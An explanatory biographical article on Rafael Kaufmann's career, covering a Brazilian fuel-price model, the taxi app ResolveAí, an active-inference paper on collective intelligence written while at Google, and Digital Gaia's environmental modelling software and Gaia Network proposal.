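# Rafael Kaufmann: career from mathematics and Google to Digital Gaia and AI safety

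## Mathematics, consulting and a taxi app, 2001 to 2015

Rafael Kaufmann trained as a mathematician in Rio de Janeiro, cofounded a taxi-booking company, worked at Google and then started Digital Gaia, a company that models land and ecosystems to support decisions about them. Readers of AI safety writing are most likely to see Kaufmann's name alongside Roman Leventov's. The two proposed the Gaia Network, an open network of linked causal models for science, decisions and AI safety. Kaufmann has also written on collective intelligence, the ability of people or machines to solve problems as a group.

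Much of this work relies on Bayesian statistical models, which represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as data arrive. A world model represents how part of the world works and is used to predict the effects of actions. Active inference is a theory in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its model and what it observes or prefers.

### The sources

The public record of Kaufmann's career is thin and relies almost entirely on Kaufmann's own account. It consists of an organisation-chart profile, a conference biography, a few press reports, company papers, recorded talks and forum posts.

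The fullest account of the years before Google is The Org's *Rafael Kaufmann Nedal*, an undated profile on a website that publishes companies' organisation charts. It is the only source for the master's degree, the consulting job and two short ventures between 2013 and 2015. The profile cites no evidence and reads like a CV, and its dates need some care. It has Kaufmann at Google until 2022, but in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, a talk by Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor to the biologist Michael Levin's research group, Kaufmann recalled having already left Google when the paper under discussion came out, in 2021.

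Press coverage is less independent than it looks. The best report on the taxi company, The Next Web's *Brazilian taxi booking startup ResolveAÍ* (2012), relied on Kaufmann for its account of the company's growth. The research papers are easier to check, at least on technical matters. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) published their equations and experiment code for *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, so readers can test the method themselves. They also disclosed in a footnote that some of them were affiliated with the Gaia project, which they cite.

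Sources spell Kaufmann's name differently, so searching for him may take several tries. The Org uses the longer name Kaufmann Nedal, The Next Web printed "Kauffmann", and the web page for the talk has "Kaufman" in its title. The roles match across the variants. The Next Web's "Kauffmann" was chief technology officer of ResolveAí, and The Org lists the same post for Kaufmann Nedal.

### Mathematics and fuel prices

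Kaufmann took a master's degree in mathematics at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), where The Org dates their studies from 2001 to 2005. A Brazilian master's normally takes about two years, and the profile lists no bachelor's degree, so the entry may well cover both degrees. No thesis title or supervisor is available to show what Kaufmann worked on, but NEXT Conference's *Rafael Kaufmann*, a speaker biography from the Google years, gives a hint. It lists "mathematical physicist" (someone who studies physical theories using rigorous mathematics) among Kaufmann's earlier occupations.

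In the talk to Levin's group, Kaufmann also mentioned a background in Bayesian modelling. The first record of it comes from Kaufmann's work between 2006 and 2011 for FGV Projetos, the consulting arm of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution. Most of the work was economic and business consulting. The one achievement The Org highlights is a Bayesian model of long-run regional and global fuel prices, which appeared in a joint white paper with the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young.

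That white paper is most likely Ernst & Young Terco and FGV Projetos' *Brasil sustentável*, a Portuguese-language study of the oil, ethanol and gas markets, with data up to 2010 and projections to 2020. The publishers, subject and period all fit. The study covers world markets as well as those of Brazil and the United States, which would explain "regional and global". The match is still an inference. In the introduction, FGV Projetos credits its technical team, coordinated by Fernando Blumenschein, but does not mention Kaufmann, and the description of the method does not include the word "Bayesian". The white paper could also be an earlier study in the same series, since one of the previous six dealt with the energy sector, but this one, the seventh, is the one built around fuel prices.

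The team called its model Mipe, from the Portuguese for "integrated model of energy projections". It started from seven drivers, the forces that the team expected to shape prices up to 2020:

- growth in the supply of oil
- growth in the capacity to produce ethanol
- subsidies for ethanol
- energy efficiency and the switch to other fuels
- economic growth
- the value of the dollar
- the pricing policy of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company

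For each driver, the team adopted a scenario and wrote equations for its effect on prices. Oil supply, for example, affects prices because some oil costs more to produce. Ernst & Young Terco and FGV Projetos put the cost of producing a barrel at $45 to $60 in the Middle East, $70 in Brazil's new deep-water "pre-salt" fields, $90 from oil sands and $110 for liquid fuel made from coal or natural gas. If demand exceeds the supply of cheap barrels, buyers need the more expensive ones, and the price must rise enough to cover the cost of producing them.

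Ethanol also links sugar to the fuel market. About 85% of Brazilian mills could make either sugar or ethanol from their cane, and they chose by comparing expected prices, so a high sugar price shifted cane from ethanol to sugar. Petrobras did not pass on price swings that it considered temporary, so Brazilian fuel prices followed the world market only loosely, while consumer prices in the United States followed international markets.

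Some of the equations described rates of change, so the software moved the model forward through time in small steps. It used the standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which estimates the rate of change four times within each step and advances by a weighted average. Where a parameter was uncertain, the team could enter a probability distribution instead of a single number. The software then drew a value for each uncertain parameter, ran the equations and recorded the resulting prices, repeating this thousands of times with new draws. One run might combine fast economic growth with a weak dollar and produce a high oil price. The spread of the results gave a plausible range for each price, and the team could also see which driver's uncertainty mattered most in each market.

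A Bayesian model needs something more, a rule for learning the distributions from data. Let x be an unknown quantity, such as how strongly demand for fuel responds to economic growth, and let o be the observed record of past prices. The modeller starts with a prior, p(x), a spread of plausible values with a probability attached to each. The modeller also specifies how likely the observed prices would be under each value. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability p(o, x), and the revised belief, called the posterior, is

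p(x | o) = p(o, x) / p(o),

where p(o) is the overall probability of the observations. Values of x that made the observed prices likely gain weight, and the others lose it. A forecaster can then draw from the posterior and simulate forward, much as Mipe did.

The published description of Mipe covers the forward simulation but not this updating rule. The team advised users to re-estimate and recalibrate the model periodically as markets changed, which loosely resembles Bayesian practice. Perhaps Kaufmann used Bayesian estimation to set some of the distributions, or "Bayesian" in the profile may loosely mean any model built on probabilities. If Kaufmann did work on Mipe, they were combining causal structure, explicit uncertainty and simulated futures more than a decade before Walters and colleagues used simulated futures to judge the risk of a self-driving car's next moves.

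The profile's claim of "proven accuracy" for the fuel-price model is harder to accept. The profile gives no error figure and no comparison of forecasts with actual prices, so it is unclear whether "proven" means that the model was tested against past prices or that its forecasts later matched the market. If the model was Mipe, its makers, Ernst & Young Terco and FGV Projetos, were more cautious. They warned that short-lived shocks can have lasting effects on energy markets, because people cannot easily reverse the decisions they make in response. They also said that rare, high-impact events, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the oil shocks of the 1970s, are hard to build into any statistical model. The response of oil producers was also ambiguous, since high prices might lead them to pump faster or to hold reserves back. The team urged users to keep in mind the factors the model left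 out, so as not to be surprised by them.

### ResolveAí

By The Org's dates, Kaufmann cofounded ResolveAí in 2010, the year before he left FGV Projetos. He was ResolveAí's chief technology officer and a developer. Passengers used the service to find a taxi by smartphone or on the web. Marapas (2014), in *The ResolveAÍ App Updates Brazil's Cabs*, wrote that ResolveAí, unlike Uber, worked with the existing taxi trade and updated each cab's communication and payment systems to fit the app.

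The company went through 21212, an accelerator (a programme that helps young companies grow) active in Brazil and New York. It presented at the accelerator's first Demo Day in March 2012, and that August was a finalist in a start-up competition at The Next Web's Latin American conference. Kaufmann told The Next Web that 21212 had "helped a lot". Graduates of the programme kept access to contacts and could rent space cheaply in a shared office.

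On 19 October 2012, The Next Web reported that ResolveAí listed 4,500 cars in 21 cities and planned to reach 23 soon. Kaufmann expected downloads of its iPhone and Android apps to reach 80,000 by the end of the month. These numbers are respectable for a company seven months past its first Demo Day, but they don't include rides, repeat customers or revenue, which matter most to a taxi service. Although the average was a little over 200 cars per city, most of the cars could have been in a few cities, making the app of little use to passengers elsewhere.

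Money was the more obvious problem. ResolveAí was trying to raise $2.5 million in a series A round, typically a start-up's first large investment from venture capital firms. Earlier the same month, its competitor Easy Taxi had received almost twice that amount, $4.93 million, from Rocket Internet, a German company that builds and funds start-ups. The Next Web saw no reason to think ResolveAí's round would fail, given investors' growing interest in Brazilian transport, but there is no known report that it closed.

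The Org calls ResolveAí's product "Brazil's first taxi app", and the founding dates support the claim. ResolveAí was founded in 2010. According to The Standard CIO's *Easy Taxy se consolida como plataforma global de soluciones* (2015), Easy Taxi began at a Startup Weekend event in Rio de Janeiro four years earlier, which means 2011 and would put ResolveAí a year ahead.

But the claim is about launching an app, and a company can exist long before its product does. No launch date for ResolveAí's app has been found, and the 2010 founding date comes only from the profile. Marapas traced the company's origin to 21212, whose first Demo Day took place in March 2012. If the app was developed in that programme, it may have launched at about the same time as Easy Taxi's, or later. Even if it launched before Easy Taxi's, a smaller service could have preceded both. ResolveAí was clearly among the early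 Brazilian taxi apps, and it is plausible but unproven that it was the first.

ResolveAí was still growing in December 2014, when Marapas reported that it had access to more than 10,000 taxis, more than twice as many as two years earlier. By August 2015, however, The Standard CIO reported that Easy Taxi was operating in 30 countries and 420 cities and had added a payment system and a service for companies. Marapas's short item is the last known evidence that ResolveAí was operating. It is unclear whether its owners later sold, merged or closed it, or when Kaufmann left. The latest dated evidence of him in the job is the October 2012 interview.

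### re.Inventa/IRES and RioLabs

Before that last report of ResolveAí, Kaufmann had started working at re.Inventa/IRES, a non-profit initiative. According to The Org, they were a project leader there from 2013 to 2015 and focused on raising funds. The profile doesn't give the initiative's purpose or the amount Kaufmann raised. In 2015 Kaufmann founded RioLabs, whose business is also unclear. They stayed for only a few months and joined Google the same year.

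## Google and the turn to collective intelligence, 2015 to 2021

At Google, Kaufmann held two non-research roles, technical program manager and product operations manager. A technical program manager usually coordinates engineering projects across several teams, and a product operations manager looks after the processes that product teams depend on. The Org doesn't list dates, products or teams for either role.

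While at Google, Kaufmann was also a founder of eex, which his NEXT Conference speaker biography describes as "an open-source repository of sustainable design", presumably a public collection of designs that anyone could reuse. The biography is the only known source for eex, and it is unclear what kinds of design the repository held, who else founded it or whether anyone used it.

The biography is more useful as evidence of Kaufmann's interests, mentioning a passion for "scaling the global collective intelligence" and for resilient systems that combine people and technology. In 2020 Kaufmann also published a book chapter, "Gaianomics, or the self-designing Earth", which Kaufmann and colleagues cited the next year in the preprint of their paper on collective intelligence. So Kaufmann was interested in both the environment and collective intelligence before Digital Gaia existed.

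### From organisational effectiveness to a mathematical model

The only account of how Kaufmann became interested in collective intelligence is their own, from a talk they and colleagues gave to Levin's group, released as a podcast episode on 7 August 2024. Kaufmann was working on organisational effectiveness and wanted the engineers, product managers, finance staff and others at Alphabet, Google's parent company, to work "more as an intelligent entity". As a mathematician, Kaufmann tried to model the problem. Around the same time, they came across active inference, which suited their background in Bayesian modelling.

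This is a recollection from several years later, though the conference biography supports part of it. There is no sign that Google used the resulting model, which describes simulated agents and contains no company data.

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted their mathematical model to connect two kinds of research. Psychologists had studied the individual skills that help groups. One analysis of 1,356 groups, for example, found that social perceptiveness (skill at reading other people) and the way members interacted strongly predicted a group's score on a test of collective intelligence. Other researchers had studied groups as whole systems and looked for patterns such as synchrony. The model was meant to predict how a change in individuals' abilities would affect the group.

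### How active inference works

Active inference comes from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others first proposed to explain the brain. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* summarises the central idea: living things tend to resist disorder, so the brain tries to minimise uncertainty or surprise. Active inference turns this into a procedure a programmer can write down. Suppose a simulated agent is looking for food on a ring of cells and cannot tell directly which cell it is in.

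1. **Model.** The agent stores a probability for each cell, which is its "belief" about where it is. It also stores how likely its food sensor is to fire in each cell and how a move changes its position.
2. **Prediction.** From the belief and the latest move, the model gives a probability for each possible sensor reading.
3. **Belief update.** The real reading arrives, and the agent shifts probability towards the cells where that reading was likely.
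4. **Action.** The agent also stores a "desired" set of probabilities, which is highest at the food. It compares the possible moves and takes the one that should bring its position closest to the desired pattern.

Free energy is the score that the agent minimises in both the update and the action. Let x be the agent's position, o the sensor reading and q(x) the belief. Then

F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(o, x)],

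with the sum running over all cells. Bayes's rule says that p(o, x) = p(x | o) p(o), so the same quantity splits in two:

F = D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | o)) − ln p(o).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct answer, the Bayesian posterior. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise, which is large when the reading was improbable under the model. Free energy is therefore never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal when the belief matches the posterior.

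Suppose an agent can be in only two places, near the food or away from it, and starts at 50% for each. Its sensor fires with probability 0.8 near the food and 0.2 away from it. When the sensor fires, the joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so p(o) is 0.5 and the surprise is about 0.69. If the agent keeps its 50–50 belief, its free energy is about 0.92. If it moves to the Bayesian answer, 80% near and 20% away, its free energy falls to its minimum of about 0.69.

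With two places, or even 60, a computer could apply Bayes's rule directly. Lowering F is more useful in large models, where calculating p(o) means adding up too many possibilities. An agent can still get close to the right belief by lowering F a little at a time.

To choose the agent's action, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced q with the desired probabilities and calculated F for each possible move. In their program, the agent actually chooses its move before updating its belief, because the calculation is more stable that way.

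### Two agents on a ring

The journal *Entropy* published *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* on 29 June 2021. Kaufmann wrote it with Pranav Gupta, who was at Carnegie Mellon University's business school, and Jacob Taylor, who was at Oxford and the Australian National University. Gupta's PhD at Carnegie Mellon was also on collective intelligence. The preprint credits Kaufmann alone with the formal analysis, and Kaufmann and Gupta with the software, so Kaufmann probably did most of the mathematics.

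The three started from a single-agent model by Simon McGregor and others and added a second agent. The agents share a ring of 60 cells. At each step, an agent can move one cell in either direction or stay put, and it receives a one-bit signal from its food sensor. The agents differ in "perceptiveness", the highest probability with which the sensor can fire, which is 0.99 for the strong agent and 0.05 for the weak one. Even in the best spot, the weak agent's sensor fires only about once in 20 steps.

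Each agent has two equally desirable targets, one shared with its partner and one private. The private targets are 15 cells from the shared one, on opposite sides. Neither agent knows its own position, but each sees exactly how far away the other is and which way it just moved.

Kaufmann and colleagues then gave the agents two further abilities. The first was theory of mind, which means inferring what someone else believes or intends. An agent with theory of mind keeps a second set of probabilities, for its partner's position. It knows which cells the partner wants to reach, and assumes that the partner tends to stay where it wants to be and otherwise to move towards a more desirable cell. If the partner stays put, it has probably found a target. Since the agent also knows the distance between them, it can then work out its own position.

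A parameter α, the agent's "alterity", sets how much this evidence counts. The program blends the evidence from the partner with a flat distribution over all N cells:

αq + (1 − α)/N.

At α = 0 the blend is completely flat, and the partner has no influence. The weak agent's α was 0.2 in the runs with theory of mind, and the strong agent's α was always 0.

The second ability, goal alignment, lets the agents give less weight to their private targets. The program multiplies the private part of each agent's desires by (1 − γ), so at γ = 0 the private and shared targets count equally, and at γ = 1 only the shared target remains. (The paper's text misprints the second value as 0, but its table of settings has 1.)

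The team tested all four combinations, with 180 runs of each and three starts from every cell.

| Model | Theory of mind (weak agent) | Goal alignment (both agents) | Weak agent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| 2 | Yes | No | Faster than in model 1 | No apparent gain |
| 3 | No | Yes | Slower than in model 2 | Better than in models 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Clear improvement | Best |

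Theory of mind alone helped the weak agent find a target, but not necessarily the shared one. In models 1 and 2, both agents pursued shared and private targets about equally often, so the group gained nothing from the weak agent's better navigation. Goal alignment alone led both agents to pursue the same target, but the weak agent still had little information about where it was.

One run of model 4 shows how the two abilities worked together. The strong agent worked out its position after 25 to 50 steps, went to the shared target and stayed there. The weak agent wandered almost at random until about step 150. By then the strong agent's behaviour was clear enough for the weak agent to infer both positions, and it headed for the target too. There was only one target, so a stationary partner was likely to be there.

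### Too much theory of mind

An agent that relies heavily on its partner can become sure it is in one cell when it is in another. Its belief about its own position depends on its belief about its partner's, and vice versa, so if both beliefs start out slightly wrong, each can reinforce the other. Kaufmann and colleagues compared this to "the blind leading the blind", because a weak agent fixes on the path of a stronger one that is itself overconfident about where it is going.

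In the blending formula, the partner's influence grows quickly with α. If the partner's evidence points with certainty to one cell in a ring of 60, an α of 0.2 makes that cell 16 times as likely as any other. At 0.5 the factor is 61, and at 0.9 it is 541, enough to outweigh a great many readings from the agent's own sensor. The team concluded that no single value is best. An agent with poor senses should gain more from watching others than one with good senses.

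They saw a parallel in basketball. Research they cite found that expert teams focus less on their teammates and more on the game around them than novice teams do.

The argument is convincing, but the paper's experiments barely test it. In the talk he and his colleagues gave to Levin's group, Kaufmann said that they "observe a Goldilocks effect", meaning that too little and too much theory of mind are both harmful. But the published results cover only α values of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for the weak agent. The pattern at 0.5, which is mentioned in a note, was similar to that at 0.2. The paper reports no runs at higher values, where the harm from too much theory of mind should appear, and none in which the strong agent attends to the weak one. The claim that too much theory of mind is harmful is therefore supported only by the equations.

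One hint of overconfidence appeared in model 4, where the weak agent finished with a more sharply peaked belief than the strong agent, despite having a much poorer sensor. The team hadn't expected this and looked into it only after a reviewer asked. Their best guess was that it was an artefact of the method. The strong agent spends most of its time near the target, so the weak agent keeps collecting evidence for the same few cells and grows very confident about them.

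### Measuring the group

To score collective performance, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the two-agent world, each with its food in a different place. They treated the whole set as one large agent. The share of agents in each cell stands in for the large agent's belief, and its model expects agents to be close to their food. The score is again a divergence:

F_group = D_KL(q_agents ‖ p_group).

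It falls as the agents gather where the food is. A complete run by all the pairs counts as a single belief update for the group. In the talk, Kaufmann compared the setup to many pairs decoding different pieces of one problem in parallel.

Model 3's improvement in the group's score is unsurprising, because the group's goal is the shared target and goal alignment removes every other target. The comparison between models 2 and 4 is more informative, because it shows that theory of mind helped the group only when the agents' goals matched. For a large company, this would suggest that helping staff understand each other's work may achieve little until they share a goal. The model is far too simple to establish that, but whether it is true is close to the question Kaufmann started with at Google.

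The paper also describes the alignment as emerging from the agents' own interaction, without outside incentives. This is only partly true of the experiment, because the team assigned the shared targets and set γ by hand. The team left showing that shared goals could arise from interaction to future work, and suggested a slower outer loop in which the group would act on its surroundings and learn the best values of α and γ over many runs.

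Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The simulations were meant to explore, "not to test hypotheses". The group forms a belief but never acts on it, so it performs only half of active inference. Each agent interacts only with the other agent in its pair. The team called its results illustrative and reported no statistical tests.

Other researchers noticed the paper. A 2022 editorial in *Entropy*, *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*, described the model as a potential "workbench" for simulating collective intelligence at many scales. The editorial introduced the special issue that included the paper, so some favorable comment was to be expected. The Australian National University's page for Kaufmann and colleagues' paper lists 31 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

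The 2021 model assumes that a set of agents can count as one larger agent, an assumption that later work has examined. In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues studied how the models of individuals relate to the model of the group they form. The abstract of the 2024 preprint includes the condition that the group must maintain a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary through which all influence between the group and the outside world passes. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor included such a boundary in their model but left its outgoing half, the group's actions, undefined.

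In the talk to Levin's group, Kaufmann later called the paper's modelling "pretty outdated", said that they now do it quite differently, and advised listeners to take the work "with a grain of salt". They still thought the results held. That may well be right for the main finding, which has a simple explanation, but Kaufmann didn't mention repeating the experiment with newer methods.

### When Kaufmann left Google

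Kaufmann probably left Google in the first half of 2021, although The Org lists the year as 2022. Kaufmann recalled writing the paper at Google and leaving before it came out. Kaufmann and colleagues' preprint listed them as an independent researcher in April 2021, so they may have left by then. The episode notes for *Digital Gaia*, a podcast interview on Podbean, give their time at Google as six years, which also suggests they left in 2021 if they started in 2015.

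The published version of the paper, from June 2021, lists Kaufmann as independent but prints a google.com e-mail address. The address could date from an earlier draft, or Kaufmann may have left Google between April and June. The Org's date is less plausible, since the same profile gives October 2021 as Kaufmann's start at Digital Gaia. The two jobs could have overlapped, for instance if Kaufmann was on leave, but a mistake in the profile is more likely.

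## Starting Digital Gaia, 2021 to 2023

Kaufmann left Google to found a company that would apply active inference to the economy and the environment. In a talk that Kaufmann and colleagues gave to Levin's group, Kaufmann recalled that this decision grew out of work extending the 2021 paper's ideas to model how economic agents (people and organisations that make economic decisions) interact with environmental risks, including those from climate change. A farmer who drains a wetland, for example, may raise the risk of floods downstream, which then affect other people's harvests and loans. Kaufmann wanted to model such effects at several scales, much as the paper had treated many pairs of agents as one larger agent.

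### Founders and dates

The Org lists Kaufmann as Digital Gaia's chief technology officer from October 2021, but he and the Digital Gaia team gave 2022 as the founding year in the company's first white paper. Both dates can be right if the founders worked together for a few months before registering the company. No known registration record confirms when it was founded.

Ned Harvey is the only person whom sources explicitly call a cofounder. Panorama Global, a non-profit whose board includes Harvey, describes him in its profile *Ned Harvey* as overseeing the business and commercial side. He had left RMI (formerly the Rocky Mountain Institute), a clean-energy research organisation, in May 2021, so he and Kaufmann probably left their jobs within months of each other. Podbean's notes for its interview with Kaufmann overstate Harvey's role at RMI by calling him its former head. RMI's *Ned Harvey*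 lists him as a former managing director and, earlier, chief operating officer.

Ned Harvey's Trellis speaker page for an October 2024 conference session lists him as chief executive and cofounder. He may not have been chief executive from the start, since the Panorama Global profile, which calls the company "a new venture", lists him only as cofounder.

Kaufmann's formal status is less clear. They spoke of starting the company and called it "my" company, but The Org lists them only as chief technology officer. Aera Force, an investor, called Harvey "founder" and credited the technology to an unnamed team of machine learning experts. The title of cofounder implies at least one other founder, and Kaufmann is the obvious candidate, but no complete list of founders is known.

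### Proof of impact

Digital Gaia's first product idea was a cheaper way for small environmental projects to prove that they work. A community that restores a forest can sell carbon credits, each normally representing one tonne of carbon dioxide removed or avoided, but it usually has to pay a verifier to estimate the tonnes. Digital Gaia complained that verifiers charge a lot and use methods that outsiders can't inspect, while projects that skip verification lose much of their access to funding. The company expected demand for such certificates to soon reach trillions of dollars a year. This was an ambitious forecast, because the company also described the market as small, illiquid and full of risk.

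The company planned to estimate each project's effect itself, using open models and data, and to issue "proof of impact" credits. It explained the method in Digital Gaia's *Impact Certificates [Proposals Wanted]*, a pitch on the forum of Gitcoin, a platform that funds public goods, mostly in the cryptocurrency world. The team proposed a software agent that would gather evidence from anyone who offered it, weigh it using Bayesian inference and attach the result to a blockchain token. The assessment would change as new evidence arrived. The team thought certificates whose value a trusted body fixes once were unsuitable for nature, where results depend on local and global conditions over many years.

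A probabilistic estimate also lets a project issue credits at different grades of certainty. The team's example was a credit backed by "99.99% certainty" that a project had removed one tonne. Suppose the model's estimate for a forest is a bell curve centred on 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20. There is a 95% chance that the true figure is at least 67 tonnes, so the project could issue 67 credits at that grade. At 99.99% it could issue only 25. If better measurements halved the standard deviation, it could issue 62 credits at 99.99%, so the project has a good reason to pay for better measurements.

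The top grade's 99.99% probability, though, is only as reliable as the model's treatment of rare events. A model that underestimates forest fires could get that probability badly wrong even with excellent measurements. Constant reassessment also means that a credit can lose value after someone has bought it. A company that used the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions would want to know who makes up the difference.

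### The Natural Intelligence Network

Besides planning certification, Kaufmann and the team proposed in the first white paper to give ecosystems "economic agency", because they thought human institutions could never be trusted to act for nature.

Their argument starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests and often knows more. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, but can inspect the work and withhold payment. In their argument the principal is nature, which can't do either on a human timescale. Overused soil and fisheries eventually fail, but often long after the people responsible have profited.

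Competition makes this worse. Each user of a shared pasture gains by grazing more animals, whatever the others do, but everyone loses when the grass is gone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Kaufmann and the team accepted that moral concern restrains some people and societies, but they considered it a fragile defence because those who profit from overuse can remove leaders or capture regulators. They concluded that ministries, land trusts and even decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs, groups that manage shared money through blockchain software) "can never be credible decision-making proxies for nature".

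Their answer was the Natural Intelligence Network, a collective of software agents, each tied to a real place, that would pursue both ecological recovery and prosperity. Such an agent could help with the slow feedback by forecasting the damage a drained wetland would cause in 20 years, making it harder for decision-makers to ignore.

The case against institutions is weaker. It shows that they face bad incentives, but it doesn't rule out that some could overcome them. Software has the same problem, because people choose an agent's goals, supply its data and can switch it off. Anyone who profits from overuse has as much reason to influence those people as to influence a regulator. Making an agent's workings public would make this influence harder to hide, and the company's second design was largely an attempt to provide that openness.

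### Ents

Kaufmann and the team described the second design, called Gaia, in another white paper. The paper probably dates from 2023, since it cites work from that year. They renamed the local agents Ents, which drew on GaiaHub, a shared library of model components called "skills". A skill might describe how a crop takes up water, or how a farmer weighs profit against risk.

Kaufmann later used the example of a farmer choosing between maize every year and soybeans in rotation with alfalfa. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

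The Ent first picks skills and connects them into a world model, for instance by linking a weather skill to a crop skill and the crop skill to a soil skill. A shared vocabulary ensures that "soil carbon" means the same thing in each. The Ent also assigns probabilities to the skills themselves, so it can use competing versions together. For example, one soil skill might predict that the rotation will add 0.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare in a year, while another predicts 0.2. If the Ent starts at 50% for each, it forecasts 0.4 tonnes.

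The Ent then updates its beliefs when a soil test on a trial plot shows a gain of 0.5 tonnes, with a standard error of 0.2. That result is about 2.7 times as likely under the first skill as under the second, so the first skill's probability rises to 73% and the forecast to 0.49 tonnes. The team used NumPyro, a programming library for Bayesian models, for calculations like this. It can compute the posterior exactly in small models, but in larger ones it either draws many samples from the posterior or fits a simpler distribution to it by lowering free energy, as in Kaufmann's earlier work.

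The Ent then advises the farmer by comparing plans. In the white paper, it does this using expected free energy, a score that usually rewards a plan both for leading to preferred outcomes and for reducing uncertainty, but comparing income is enough here. If the rotation earns $45 less per hectare than maize and the farmer can sell stored carbon at $100 a tonne, the choice depends on the expected carbon income. Before the soil test, this was $40, so maize was the better choice. After the test it is $49, so the Ent recommends the rotation.

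It also saves a record of the calculation, including the model, the setting in which it ran and the resulting beliefs. The record goes into a database that allows additions but no deletions. Each field has a cryptographic signature, and the record's identifier is computed from its contents, so altering the record would change the identifier. An auditor could rerun a random sample of calculations or, where feasible, check a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data.

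Finally, the Ent shares its beliefs with other Ents. The white paper's method is partial pooling, in which each farm's estimate moves towards the average of similar farms, and moves further when the farm has little data of its own. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × (farm's own average) + (1 − w) × (network average),

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between farms, σ is the standard error of one soil test and n is the number of tests. Suppose similar farms gained 0.3 tonnes on average, with τ at 0.1. With one test, w is only 0.2, and the farmer's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.34 tonnes. Carbon income is then $34, and the advice goes back to maize. If the farmer took 16 tests and they still averaged 0.5, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 0.46, just enough to favour the rotation.

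The example shows why sharing could be useful to a small farm. A single soil test is a poor guide, and few farmers can afford 16. But the result depends on which farms count as similar. If the neighbours have sandy soil and this farm has clay, pooling their tests moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

The team also wanted to reward people who contribute data and models, for instance by using Shapley values. A contribution's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributions could arrive. Suppose soil tests alone improve a forecast by 6 points, satellite images alone by 4, and the two together by 8. The soil tests add 6 points if they come first and 4 if they come second, so they get credit for 5. The images add 4 or 2, so they get credit for 3.

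Kaufmann and the team said that Gaia was reliable, safe and explainable in ways that popular deep learning systems were not. The audit trail is an advantage, but it proves only that the Ent did the calculation as recorded. If a farmer submits soil from the best corner of the field, the answer will be wrong even though the signature is valid. The design also doesn't guarantee an explanation that people can follow. A skill can be a Bayesian neural network, whose weights mean little to a reader, and the white paper does not sharply distinguish such networks from models with meaningful parts.

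### The farming pilot

When Digital Gaia posted its pitch on the Gitcoin forum, it had working prototypes of much of the assessment software and much of the apps through which land stewards and scientists would contribute. By the second white paper, the team had built a first generation of Ents that advised people as "copilots" and learned from one another. The team hoped that later Ents would manage money or land on their own.

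Most of what is known about how the software performed comes from an exchange about Kaufmann and Leventov's proposal for the Gaia Network on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter had tried to read everything they linked to but could not imagine a single person who needed the network. The commenter asked for a story about someone building a specific AI tool, the transaction costs they faced (the costs of finding, checking and agreeing on a deal) and how Gaia would reduce them, and said it would be even better to hear from a real developer who confirmed the problem.

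Kaufmann answered that the developer was their own company. The proposal, *Gaia Network*, generalised from Digital Gaia's software for farmers and leaders of restoration projects, who wanted to improve their environmental impact and prove it to donors or credit buyers. After talking to many people in farming, climate and conservation, the company had decided that the lack of transparent, unbiased measurement was the reason the world invests too little in nature. That explanation relies heavily on one cause, since even perfectly measured conservation has to compete with more profitable uses of the land.

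Kaufmann then set out how the network was supposed to grow:

1. The first farmers benefit immediately, from models built on published research and field reports.
2. Their results improve the shared estimates, so each new user gets more from joining.
3. The remaining uncertainty gives scientists a reason to refine the models and run experiments.
4. The models spread to neighbouring fields, such as greenhouses, which also need models of energy use.

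According to Kaufmann, a pilot had validated the first two steps and worked so well that its users kept calling to ask for a production-ready version. The company had not fully implemented or validated two parts of the design, the economics based on free energy and the trust models. Kaufmann considered neither crucial for a small, controlled pilot, though both would matter at scale.

This was a better answer than a made-up story, and repeated calls from users are a good sign. But Kaufmann didn't say how many farms took part, how long the pilot lasted or how far its forecasts were from later measurements. The first step is easy to believe, since a farmer can benefit from a good model without any network. The second needs evidence that forecasts improved as farms joined, and a small pilot can provide only weak evidence of that. The missing trust models also matter a great deal for the original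 product, because people who sell credits are paid more for a higher estimate and so have a reason to cheat that participants in a controlled pilot mostly lack.

### Funding

Digital Gaia's only outside investor on record is Aera Force, a DAO set up by the Singapore venture capital firm Aera VC. The firm launched it on 22 February 2022 with 2,000 ether, then worth about $6 million, to invest in very young companies using blockchains to tackle climate change (Aera VC, 2022). Aera Force's index lists the Digital Gaia investment under 19 September, without a year. The year was almost certainly 2022, because the index lists the investment after the fund's launch in February and its first investment in June.

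Aera Force, a DAO, didn't disclose how much funding it gave Digital Gaia. It described the company as a future "decentralized sustainability rating agency" and said it had doubted such ratings were possible until its members and outside experts looked at the software. Digital Gaia's first white paper had named DAOs among the institutions that can't be trusted to act for nature.

In its pitch on the Gitcoin forum, Digital Gaia asked for $200,000 to finance a first product within three to six months. It is unclear whether the company raised the money.

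A later campaign on Gitcoin raised much less, about $4,200. Gitcoin's page for the campaign lists $143.70 from 20 people and $4,058.76 in matching funds. Gitcoin's matching generally favours projects with many small donors, which helps explain why the match was 28 times the donations. The campaign probably ran in 2023, since its text mentions ChatGPT, which was released in late November 2022, and a follow-up application came in November 2023. Digital Gaia promoted the campaign by sponsoring the podcast episode on which Kaufmann appeared.

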